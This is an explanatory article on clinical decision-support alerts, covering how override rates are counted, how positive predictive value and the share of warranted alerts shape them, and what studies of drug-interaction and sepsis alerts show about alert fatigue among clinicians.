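# What override rates and alert responses show about alert fatigue and workflow fit in clinical AI

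## Clinical alerts and the record of how clinicians respond

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice or warnings during care. It usually works inside the electronic health record, the system in which hospital staff write notes, order drugs and tests, and read results. Some of it is unobtrusive, such as order sets, note templates and dashboards. The most visible form is the alert, a message that appears when the patient's data match a condition of concern, such as a new prescription that interacts with a drug the patient already takes. Clinicians follow some alerts and dismiss many others, and hospitals use the software's record of these responses to judge their alerts. When dismissals are frequent, hospitals often conclude that clinicians have stopped paying attention or that the software gets in the way of their work.

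Complaints about alerts are as old as computerized ordering. *Clinical Decision Support Stewardship* (Chaparro, Beus and colleagues, 2022) quotes an account from the late 1960s in which a drug-interaction message impresses the user at first, annoys him by the tenth time and insults him by the twentieth because he already knows the fact, though the message may well have been correct every time.

### From order to log entry

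Suppose a hospital doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who already takes an antipsychotic. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, and a long QT interval can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm. When the doctor signs the order, an alert appears with the names of the two drugs and a suggestion to order an electrocardiogram (ECG) or choose a different antibiotic. The doctor picks "will monitor" from a list of reasons for overriding the alert, and the order goes through.

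*CDS Hooks*, a trial-use specification from the health data standards body HL7, describes how a record system and a decision-support service communicate when a clinician signs an order. The record system sends the service a request containing a unique identifier for that event and, typically, the identities of the user and the patient. The request may also include clinical data that the service needs, such as the current drug list. The service should respond within about half a second with "cards", each containing a short summary and a source, and sometimes suggested actions and a list of reasons for declining them.

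Once the doctor responds, the record system can send feedback to the service. This contains the card's identifier, an outcome of "accepted" or "overridden", the time of the response and, optionally, a coded reason for an override and a typed comment. The record system sends no feedback on ignored cards, partly because the doctor may still act on them later. The feedback also doesn't include the time the card appeared, so measuring dwell time, the interval between the card's appearance and the response, requires a second timestamp from the record system.

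Vendors also keep their own logs, and Sevocity's *CDSI Report*, a manual page from one health record vendor, describes a typical one. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), a certification text from the US federal office that sets requirements for health record software, lists the minimum that certified products must be able to export. The three lists overlap but are not identical.

| Item | HL7 | ONC minimum | Sevocity |
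|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time of response | Date | Date and time |
| User | In the original request | Yes | Available as a filter |
| Patient | In the original request | Not on the list | Account number |
| Alert | Card identifier | Intervention | Intervention |
| Response | Accepted or overridden | Action taken | Action |
| Reason | Optional code and comment | User feedback, if any | Reason, if applicable |

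Researchers could not study dwell time from a log that held only the ONC minimum, and they would need other data to find the patient's chart. The minimum applies only to what ONC terms evidence-based interventions, so it does not cover predictive models. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that a revised criterion, which takes effect on December 28, 2026, drops the requirement that developers supply "source attributes", background information about each intervention. Hospitals that want to know what an alert was based on will depend more on their contracts with vendors.

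The override reason is the only one of these fields that bears directly on why the doctor declined the alert, and it often gives little detail. In a tertiary hospital, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that physicians chose "will monitor" for 33.0% of overridden alerts and said they would adjust the dose for 27.1%. For another 25.7%, they noted that the patient had tolerated the combination before. They selected no reason for 13% and typed one for 0.6%. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that providers chose "other" in 19.7% of overrides but typed an explanation in only 3.6%. A reason such as "will monitor" also records only what the physician intends to do, so someone has to check the chart to find out whether the monitoring, such as an ECG, took place.

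An alert's menu of responses also limits what a count of those responses can show. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The reasons users could select for overriding it were that they would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart, or "other". They could also postpone the alert to the next visit, which they did 14.6% of the time (whether a postponement counts as an override depends on the counting rule). In 98 typed comments, users raised issues that weren't on the menu: the decision belonged to another physician, the patient could not tolerate the drug, the advice was wrong, or the alert disrupted the visit.

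### Rules, risk scores and language models

Most of the alerts that researchers have studied come from fixed rules. If the record contains one thing and the clinician does another, the software shows a message. The rule may concern two interacting drugs, an allergy or an overdue vaccination, and in principle anyone can read it and check it. Its mistakes tend to come from bad data or from facts that the rule leaves out. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, 15 of them clinicians who receive alerts. One clinician described patients whose itching from opioids had long ago gone into the record as an allergy, so that every new opioid order sets off a warning. (Only four of about 444 clinicians responded to the general invitation and colleagues suggested the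 other eleven, so the interviews may over-represent people with strong views about alerts.)

ONC defines predictive decision support as technology whose algorithms or models "derive relationships from training data". A widely used example is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the record vendor Epic. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model combines 66 features of the patient's data into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). An alert appears when the score passes a threshold chosen by each health system, so the number of alerts depends on that choice. The alert doesn't need an order to trigger it, so it can reach a clinician who is in the middle of something else.

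Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read free text and flag, for example, a drug that a note mentions but the treatment plan omits. The ONC definition does not name them but is broad enough to include them. One clinician in Khan and Schnipper's interviews wished for a model that could interpret an alert using the patient's whole chart. Such a model may word its warnings differently each time, in which case a log that stored only the alert's name would not show what the clinician had read. Most of the evidence on overrides comes from fixed-rule medication alerts, and applying those findings to risk scores or language models therefore requires a separate argument.

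### Interruptive alerts, soft stops and hard stops

An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until the clinician answers it, while a passive alert lets the work continue. The same advice can take either form. For *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Blecker, Pandya and colleagues built a recommendation to prescribe a particular heart drug to inpatients with heart failure both as a pop-up at order entry and as an item in a sidebar.

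A passive alert can still be easy to see. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a colored message at the edge of the screen in operating rooms. Its designers avoided a pop-up because one might appear during a serious event with the patient. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes drug warnings that appear under the prescription line in red, orange or blue and vanish when the doctor revises the order as recommended. The warnings never block the doctor, so a researcher has to check the finished order to learn whether the doctor took the advice.

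Interruptive alerts differ in how hard they are to get past. A soft stop lets the clinician continue without involving anyone else, after acknowledging the message or giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order or allows it only after a substantial further step, such as a call to a pharmacist or medical specialist (an example from *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*).

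Authors do not use "soft stop" and "hard stop" consistently. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop is an alert that requires a reason, whereas *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* counts any alert that needs a response as a hard stop and uses "soft stop" for those the prescriber can close without a decision. An alert that will not close until the doctor gives a reason is therefore a soft stop under the first definition and a hard stop under the second, so readers comparing studies have to check what each alert required.

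Clinicians cannot override a true hard stop, so a low override rate reflects the design and is not evidence that they agreed with the alert. Blocking can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that a near hard stop caused clinically important delays in treatment. In the same review, only interruptive alerts had support from randomized trials. The studies of passive alerts all reported positive results, but none was randomized. This gives hospitals some reason to keep using interruptive alerts despite the disruption.

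### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and warranted share

Sensitivity is the fraction of real cases in which the alert fires. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the fraction of alerts for which the flagged condition is present or later develops. Specificity is the fraction of patients without the condition for whom the alert does not fire. PPV depends on both sensitivity and specificity.

Take 10,000 patients, of whom 1%, or 100, have the condition. An alert with 90% sensitivity fires for 90 of them. With 90% specificity it also fires for 10% of the 9,900 healthy patients, which makes 990 false alerts. Out of 1,080 alerts, 90 are true, so the PPV is about 8%. If 10% of the patients had the condition, the same alert would produce 900 true and 900 false alerts, and a PPV of 50%. In general:

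PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The detector is the same in both hospitals, but a clinician who handled every alert perfectly would dismiss about 92% of them in the first and half in the second.

Real sepsis alerts show the same effect. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, includes a system with 93.2% sensitivity and 98.4% specificity but a PPV of only 21.0%. Those figures imply that roughly one patient in 200 had sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data* simulated one algorithm at the low and high ends of sepsis prevalence in US hospitals. The algorithm's PPV rose from 8.3% at a prevalence of 1.8% to 40.25% at 12%.

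PPV also depends on whether predictions are counted per hospitalization or per hour. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospitalizations in one health system, 3.3% of them with sepsis, while the Epic model ran without showing clinicians its output. When they used the highest score from each hospitalization, sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The PPV on a ward would probably match neither figure exactly, because many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. The study is a preprint, and it tested the general version of the model, which might do better after tuning to local patients.

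Even a true alert can be useless. An alert is warranted if its suggested action is right for this patient now and has not already been taken. The warranted share is the fraction of alerts shown that meet this test, and it is usually lower than the PPV. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* gives examples of false alerts and of true alerts that were not warranted. Some alerts fired for two blood thinners prescribed within the same 14-day window, although the patient never had them together, so the flagged condition was absent. Others correctly flagged two QT-prolonging drugs that the patient was to receive, but staff had already arranged a follow-up ECG, so the doctor had nothing left to do.

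Sepsis alerts raise a similar problem. Tuttle and colleagues count sepsis as having begun only once clinicians have ordered cultures and antibiotics and other criteria are met. An alert at that point would be correct but would recommend treatment already under way. The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or learned anything new from them.

A response log doesn't record what share of cases triggered an alert (sensitivity) or what share of alerts were warranted. A missed case produces no alert, so it has no entry, and only a judgment about the individual patient can establish whether an alert was warranted. Hospitals may still favor sensitivity when they design alerts. A member of a committee that approves alerts told Khan and Schnipper that the balance leans towards over-alerting, for fear of missing something. Lowering the threshold on a risk score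 catches more cases, but usually also increases the proportion of alerts that are false.

### Why hospitals watch responses

The record system automatically logs responses to every alert in the same format. Patient outcomes are much harder to use. Chaparro and colleagues give the example of an alert that tells staff a patient is due for a COVID vaccine, where the outcome that matters is the proportion of eligible patients who get vaccinated. That proportion takes more work to measure and can't be used to compare the alert with one for drug interactions. Vaccination might also have risen anyway because of a campaign or a change in public mood. An acceptance rate avoids these problems, and an analyst can calculate it for every alert in the hospital.

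Chaparro and colleagues point out that a simple override count lumps justified overrides together with failures to follow good advice, and treats it as a success when a clinician accepts a wrong alert and makes an error. To separate these cases, clinicians who know the context generally have to review charts by hand. An easier method is to check whether the intended action took place within an hour of the alert. This includes cases where a doctor closes the alert and then takes the intended action another way, though it cannot show that the alert was the cause.

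People in the same hospital may also disagree about what counts as success. In Khan and Schnipper's study, the information systems specialist considered an alert really good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. The clinicians cared whether an alert was relevant to the patient in front of them and whether the interruption was proportionate to the danger.

When a doctor orders an antibiotic and overrides a QT alert, the log may record only the time, the user, the patient, the alert, the response "overridden" and the reason "will monitor". The doctor may have overridden the alert because an ECG was already booked for that afternoon, or may have clicked the first reason on the list without reading it. The doctor may also have been covering the ward overnight and signing an order that a specialist team had already decided on, in which case the alert went to the wrong person. The log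 entry would be the same in each case, so it can't show on its own whether the override was due to the alert, the clinician or the workflow.

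## What an override rate counts

An override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number of alerts shown. Both numbers depend on decisions an analyst makes later, such as whether to count an alert that fires four times for one patient as one alert or four. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of research on alerts. Ten reported an override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Much of the research on overrides therefore rests on a simple count that can more than double when the counting rule changes.

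### Alerts, orders and patients

Override rates are usually calculated per alert. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) analyzed 18 months of prescribing in the emergency department of a Seoul teaching hospital. During 101,186 visits, physicians entered 748,339 medication orders, which set off 102,887 alerts. The physicians overrode 65,616 of them, which is 63.8% of alerts, 8.8 overrides per 100 orders, or 65 per 100 visits. The first figure describes how physicians respond once an alert appears, while the other two describe how much overriding the department's work involves. If the hospital switched off half of its alerts at random, the 63.8% would barely change, but the other two figures would halve.

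Counting every firing of a repeated alert usually raises the override rate, because an alert tends to fire again after an override and stop after an acceptance. Suppose an alert about a missing blood test fires during 40 hospital stays. In 20 of them, the doctor orders the test at the first alert. In the other 20, the doctor never orders it, and the alert fires four times in each. The doctors have overridden 80 of 100 alerts (80%) but declined the advice in only 20 of 40 stays (50%). The 80% is a better measure of how often the software interrupted someone to no effect, and the 50% is a better measure of how many patients went without the test.

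Analysts also have to decide which alerts clinicians could have overridden. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found 51.1 million alert events in Mayo Clinic's hospital records for the first half of 2023. Of these, 92.7% came from alerts that were passive or that the software never displayed. They limited their override rate to interruptive alerts, because a rate based on all the events would mostly have counted messages that nobody had to answer.

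Even among the interruptive alerts, eleven of about 1,500 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these eleven about 95% of the time and the remaining alerts 74.9% of the time. If Mayo had switched off the eleven, its overall override rate would have dropped to about 75% without any clinician behaving differently.

### Which responses count as overrides

Al Wahsh and colleagues counted an override when the user neither accepted nor acknowledged the alert. Ray and colleagues would also count an override when the clinician clicked "acknowledge" but then didn't follow the alert. Clicking "acknowledge" therefore lowers the override rate under the first definition but can raise it under the second.

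A provider can also override a drug-interaction alert and still follow its advice, by keeping both drugs and monitoring the patient or adjusting a dose. Of the 496 overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% and "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9%. In about three out of five overrides, then, the provider recorded an intention to do what the alert advised.

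The effect on the rate can be large. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. They gave the same two reasons for about 60% of those overrides. Counting these as acceptances would cut the rate to roughly 37%. Some of the promised monitoring probably never happened, so a rate that counted only completed actions as acceptances would fall between 37% and 92%.

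Some alerts also offer a "remind me later" option. In the blood-test example, suppose that 15 of the 80 overrides were postponements. The override rate is 80% if postponements count as overrides and 65% if they count only as alerts shown. If the analyst leaves them out, the rate is 65 out of 85, or 76%. In the kidney disease study described earlier, users postponed a similar share of the blood pressure alerts, 14.6%.

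*Impact of pharmacist-evaluated clinical decision support system alerts* used another rule. The alerts concerned drugs that reduce stomach acid, and a pharmacist reviewed them before any message went to a clinician. The study classed alerts "paused for later evaluation" as "not relevant" and calculated the acceptance rate only from the messages sent, so paused alerts did not affect it.

### Actions outside the alert window

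*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* used doctors' orders to infer how they responded to passive alerts across the whole Seoul hospital. A dose alert counted as overridden if the doctor did not adjust the dose, and an interaction alert if the doctor deleted neither drug. Most other types, such as allergy and pregnancy alerts, counted as overridden unless the doctor deleted the order. Under these rules, doctors overrode 61.9% of about 2.7 million alerts.

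Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts from the same hospital's emergency department and followed the orders for longer. They counted an alert as overridden if the physician left the order unchanged or if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours. Many physicians removed an order when the alert appeared and then placed it again. The override rate under this rule was 92.9%.

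The counting rule does not explain all of the gap between 61.9% and 92.9%. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that physicians frequently overrode, and the hospital had changed its drug database since the earlier study. It is fairer to compare the two rules within the sample of 382 alerts. In the log, 200 of these were overridden and 182 were not, a split that largely reflects how the researchers drew the sample. Under the 48-hour rule, 355 counted as overridden, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances (85%) were overrides by that rule.

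Yoo and colleagues had earlier checked their log-based rule against a chart review in this department and found the rule 95% accurate. Their reviewers presumably looked at how physicians changed the order in response to the alert, not at what they prescribed later.

A repeated order may not always be a rejection of the alert. A doctor might remove a drug, check the patient's kidney function and then reorder it, in which case the alert prompted a useful check. The patient's condition can also change within two days.

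*Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two ways of measuring alert acceptance. In-dialog analysis uses clinicians' clicks on the alert itself. Event analysis looks in the patient's record for later changes that fit the alert's advice. The second method was necessary because doctors at Heidelberg University Hospital see medication alerts only if they open a separate window, and the software does not record whether they do.

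The researchers divided each hospital stay into 24-hour periods and compared the alerts displayed in one period with those in the next. If an alert disappeared while the prescription continued, they called it "absent". If it remained until the patient left or the prescription ended, they called it "persistent". The software pauses prescriptions when a patient changes wards, so alerts vanish for a few hours and then return. A shorter period would have miscounted this as an acceptance followed by a new alert.

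Bittmann and colleagues excluded 2,284 alerts for one-time prescriptions and 267 that first appeared on the day of discharge, because these could not be compared with the next day. Of the remaining 11,428 alerts, 56.1% were no longer present the next day. The share was 80.9% for alerts about drug interactions and 39.9% for alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for older patients.

Counting persistent alerts as overrides gives an override rate of about 19% for interaction alerts in Heidelberg, compared with 92% in Medina. Much of that difference may come from the Heidelberg method, which doesn't count an alert as overridden if it disappears because the doctor changed the prescription for another reason, such as side effects or the end of a course of treatment. The study had no control group to show how often such changes would have happened without alerts. This problem especially affects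 interaction alerts, because stopping either drug removes the alert. The method can also overcount overrides. Many duplicate-drug alerts concerned medicines prescribed "as needed", so an alert could persist even if the patient never received both drugs.

A longer window would include more changes that doctors would have made anyway, while a click log can overstate rejection because it misses changes made later or on another screen.

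### Published rates

The most widely quoted range, 49% to 96%, comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues of studies published up to the end of 2004. Nine of the studies they found gave figures. Each end of the range covers a single category of alert. The low end is for definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate varied between 49% and 73% over five years. The high end is for medium-severity interactions in Boston primary care.

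Some results fell below the range. Doctors at one hospital overrode 27% of warnings about serious overdoses. A Montreal study found override rates of 35% for interaction alerts and 43% for contraindication alerts, but the reviewers discounted these figures because the study had put some alerts of both kinds into a separate "toxicity" category. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a later review of 23 studies, found a similar overall range of 46.2% to 96.2%. Rates ran from 82% to 96.8% for dose alerts and from 2.1% to 87.1% for alerts about prescribing to older patients.

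Two meta-analyses have pooled override rates for drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a pooled rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their paper was still an unreviewed preprint in March 2026. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a published analysis of 16 articles, reported a pooled rate of 90% (interval 85% to 95%).

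The published analysis also reports an I² of 100%, an estimate that almost all of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the average across studies, not the range of rates that individual hospitals should expect. A hospital with a rate of 60% or 95% would be within the range that O'Sullivan and colleagues found, so neither average is a good benchmark.

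Studies of single hospitals used other methods. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in England for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* used system records of 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia. The table compares their results with those of the studies above.

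| Study | Alerts | What counted as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* | Interactions, Medina inpatients | Override at the point of prescribing | 92.2% |
| *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* | Medication, Seoul hospital | Order not changed as advised | 61.9% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Medication, Seoul emergency department | Order not changed as advised | 63.8% |
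| Park and colleagues | 20 frequently overridden alerts, same department | Order unchanged, or repeated within 48 hours | 92.9% |
| Bittmann and colleagues | Medication, Heidelberg inpatients | Alert persisted (a proxy) | 43.9% |
| Bell and colleagues | Medication, English cardiology wards | Override seen by an observer | 69% |
| *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance* | Medication, Saudi Arabia | Override in the system's usage history | 22–29%, by type of visit |

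The override rates in the two Saudi studies differ by more than 60 percentage points. The studies covered different hospitals and different mixes of alerts, so the gap is weak evidence that doctors at one hospital were more attentive than doctors at the other.

Override rates also vary within a single department, where everyone has the same software and counting rule. Yoo and colleagues found that residents overrode 64.2% of alerts, fellows 61.1% and senior faculty 55.9%. This contradicted the common expectation that experienced doctors override more because they already know what the alert tells them. Residents received about 90% of the alerts, so their responses largely determine the department's overall rate.

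The rate also rose as urgency fell, from 57.1% in the most severe of five triage categories to 68.6% in the least severe. (The article's text gives 63.5% for the least severe category, but the counts in its table work out to 68.6%.) The rate varied more by the patient's complaint, with physicians overriding 49.4% of alerts for patients with nausea or vomiting and 86.4% for patients with lacerations.

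The differences by rank and severity remained after the researchers adjusted for specialty, complaint, alert type and drug type. Residents may have read alerts less carefully than faculty or received more alerts that did not apply to their patients, either of which would raise their override rate.

### Warranted and unwarranted alerts

Every overridden alert was either warranted or unwarranted, so the total number of overrides is the sum of the two groups. Dividing each group by the number of alerts shown gives its contribution to the override rate. For the warranted alerts, that contribution equals the warranted share multiplied by the fraction of warranted alerts that clinicians overrode. The same reasoning applies to the unwarranted alerts, which gives:

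Override rate = (warranted share × share of warranted alerts overridden) + (unwarranted share × share of unwarranted alerts overridden)

Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are warranted. A clinician with perfect judgment follows those 200 and overrides the other 800, for an override rate of 80%. A clinician who dismisses 80% of alerts at random also overrides 800, made up of about 640 unwarranted alerts and 160 warranted ones. A third clinician could override all 200 warranted alerts and 600 of the others and still have the same rate.

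| Clinician | Warranted alerts overridden (of 200) | Unwarranted alerts overridden (of 800) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 0 | 800 | 80% |
| Dismisses at random | 160 | 640 | 80% |
| Poor judgment | 200 | 600 | 80% |

The override rate alone cannot distinguish these clinicians, even if we know that 20% of the alerts were warranted. A clinician with an 80% override rate could have overridden anywhere from none to all 200 of the warranted alerts. To distinguish the clinicians, someone has to determine which alerts were warranted and check how each clinician responded to them.

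An override rate higher than the share of unwarranted alerts means clinicians overrode some warranted ones. If clinicians at this hospital overrode 900 alerts and only 800 alerts were unwarranted, at least 100 of the overridden alerts were warranted. The hospital would still need an estimate of the warranted share to draw that conclusion.

An ordinary-looking override rate can also consist entirely of deliberate decisions. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where physicians could override a contraindication alert only by contacting a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. The pharmacist explained the contraindication before the physician decided. Physicians still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, close to the 63.8% in the Seoul emergency department, where a physician could ignore an alert and continue the order.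 The password requirement prevented reflexive clicking but did not guarantee that each decision was right for the patient.

The formula can sometimes recover a missing figure. In one study reviewed by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors overrode 68% of all dose alerts for patients with kidney problems but 48% of the true-positive ones. The review gives false-positive shares of 36.5% and 39% for this study and another, without making clear which is which. This study's share must be 39%, because at 36.5% doctors would have had to override more than 100% of the false alerts. Overrides of true alerts then contribute 61% × 48%, or about 29 percentage points, to the 68% override rate. Overrides of false alerts make up the other 39 points, so doctors must have overridden about 99% of the false alerts.

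Park and colleagues provide figures for every part of the formula. Their reviewers judged 28 of the 382 alerts clinically relevant, which is close to "warranted" as used here. Physicians overrode 15 of these 28 (54%) and 340 of the other 354 (96%):

(7.3% × 53.6%) + (92.7% × 96.0%) = 3.9% + 89.0% = 92.9%

Physicians followed relevant alerts far more often than irrelevant ones, but they still overrode more than half of the relevant ones. If they had followed all 28 relevant alerts, the override rate would have fallen only from 92.9% to 89.0%. When relevant alerts are this rare, a serious failure to act on them barely changes the override rate.

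The counting rule also affects this breakdown. The log classified 14 of the 28 relevant alerts and 186 of the 354 irrelevant ones as overridden, or about half of each, so relevance seemed not to affect how physicians responded. The difference between the two groups appeared only after Park and colleagues included the repeated orders. It rests on just 28 relevant alerts, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant.

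## Alert fatigue and the evidence for it

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians engage less with alerts, including warranted ones, because they see too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. It could explain why physicians in the Seoul emergency department overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that reviewers judged relevant. But the physicians could also have read those alerts and misjudged them, or had good reasons to override them that the reviewers missed. Evidence of fatigue therefore has to link overrides to earlier alerts, and which link to look for depends on how fatigue works.

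### Proposed mechanisms

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss relevant alerts among irrelevant ones. If overload is the main cause, acceptance should fall as the number of alerts per visit, the complexity of patients, or the share of uninformative alerts rises.

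The other explanation is desensitization: clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. If so, acceptance should peak soon after launch and then decline, even if the total number of alerts stays the same. A hospital would address overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work around them, and would address desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

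Clinicians may also learn to distrust an alert. Research on alarms in other settings shows that people respond less to an alarm that is often false, sometimes without realizing it. If distrust also affects clinicians' responses, acceptance should depend on how accurate an alert has been. Clinicians might start ignoring an inaccurate alert within weeks but could keep responding to an accurate one for years.

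Habit is another possibility. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. A clinician acting from habit reacts to the alert window's appearance and hardly at all to its message. The habit might therefore persist after a hospital makes the alert more accurate, at least until something disrupts the routine.

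These mechanisms can reinforce each other. A clinician may learn from false alerts to distrust a warning, and after months of dismissing it, may do so out of habit.

### Reasonable discounting

Ignoring a source that is usually wrong can be sensible. Reading an alert is worth the time if:

warranted share × benefit of acting on a warranted alert > cost of reading one alert

If an alert takes ten seconds to read and one in 100 is warranted, a clinician spends about 17 minutes reading for every warranted alert. That is little time to spend preventing a cardiac arrest, but a lot to spend learning that a cheaper brand exists. One clinician similarly told Khan and Schnipper that false positives are tolerable when the danger is serious.

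A clinician who discounts alerts in this way still responds differently to an alert that stands out, such as one for a more dangerous interaction or a very abnormal test result. A clinician with alert fatigue responds to these alerts the same way as to any other.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may engage in probability matching, responding to a signal about as often as it is warranted. The clinician described earlier, who dismissed 80% of alerts at random when 80% were unwarranted, fits this pattern. A hospital therefore can't conclude that clinicians are reading alerts just because the share they accept is close to the share that are warranted.

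Providers who override many alerts can still be making mostly good decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates, and reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of problems such as dangerously low blood pressure. The study doesn't establish whether fatigue caused these poor decisions, because it has no comparable sample from providers with lower override rates and poor decisions can have other causes.

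### The number of alerts

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders.

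There were more than a million alerts, too many to review each one for relevance, so the researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that each additional reminder per visit lowered the acceptance rate by 30%. This is a relative change, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats lowered acceptance by 10%. The number of visits per year made no difference.

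These results fit cognitive overload, but the analysis compared averages between clinicians rather than the same clinician's responses on quiet and busy days. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit may have had sicker patients, for whom more of the advice was unsuitable. The researchers adjusted for the number of recorded illnesses, but this would only partly correct for the difference.

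Low acceptance may also have caused some of the repeated alerts that appear to explain it, because alerts tend to fire again after an override. A clinician who overrides many alerts, for whatever reason, will therefore accumulate repeats and receive more reminders per visit.

The absence of a workload effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. A part-time clinician may see few patients in a year and still have hectic days. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, with acceptance almost doubling for each extra drug alert, which goes against a simple overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured cause, such as patients taking many drugs.

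The drug alerts provide little evidence for or against alert fatigue. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, and the typical clinician accepted almost none, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, a difference that remained after adjustment for patients' illnesses and repeated alerts. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on drug advice because they have less training in pharmacology.

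Ancker and colleagues also cite some smaller studies that support the overload explanation. In a chart review of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor reviewers could link to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is more direct evidence than an overall override rate, which also includes appropriate overrides. In a randomized trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%.

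In a third study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. This result is less persuasive because retiring heavily overridden alerts lowers the rate even if pharmacists respond to the remaining alerts as before. The same effect would have occurred at Mayo Clinic.

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found no statistically significant link between how many alerts physicians received and how often they overrode them. Over four days in a large teaching hospital system, 461 physicians received 2,455 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and overrode 93% of them. The number of alerts a physician received explained only 3% of the variation in override rates. Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the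 overrides.

The study could easily have missed an effect. The physicians saw an average of 1.3 of these alerts a day, or about five each over the study, so one different response would change a typical physician's override rate by about 20 percentage points. The override rate was also so high that fatigue could hardly have raised it. The p-value of 0.41 is far too large for a correlation of this size among 461 physicians, which suggests that the analysis grouped them into far fewer data points. The alert count also left out every other kind of alert the physicians saw.

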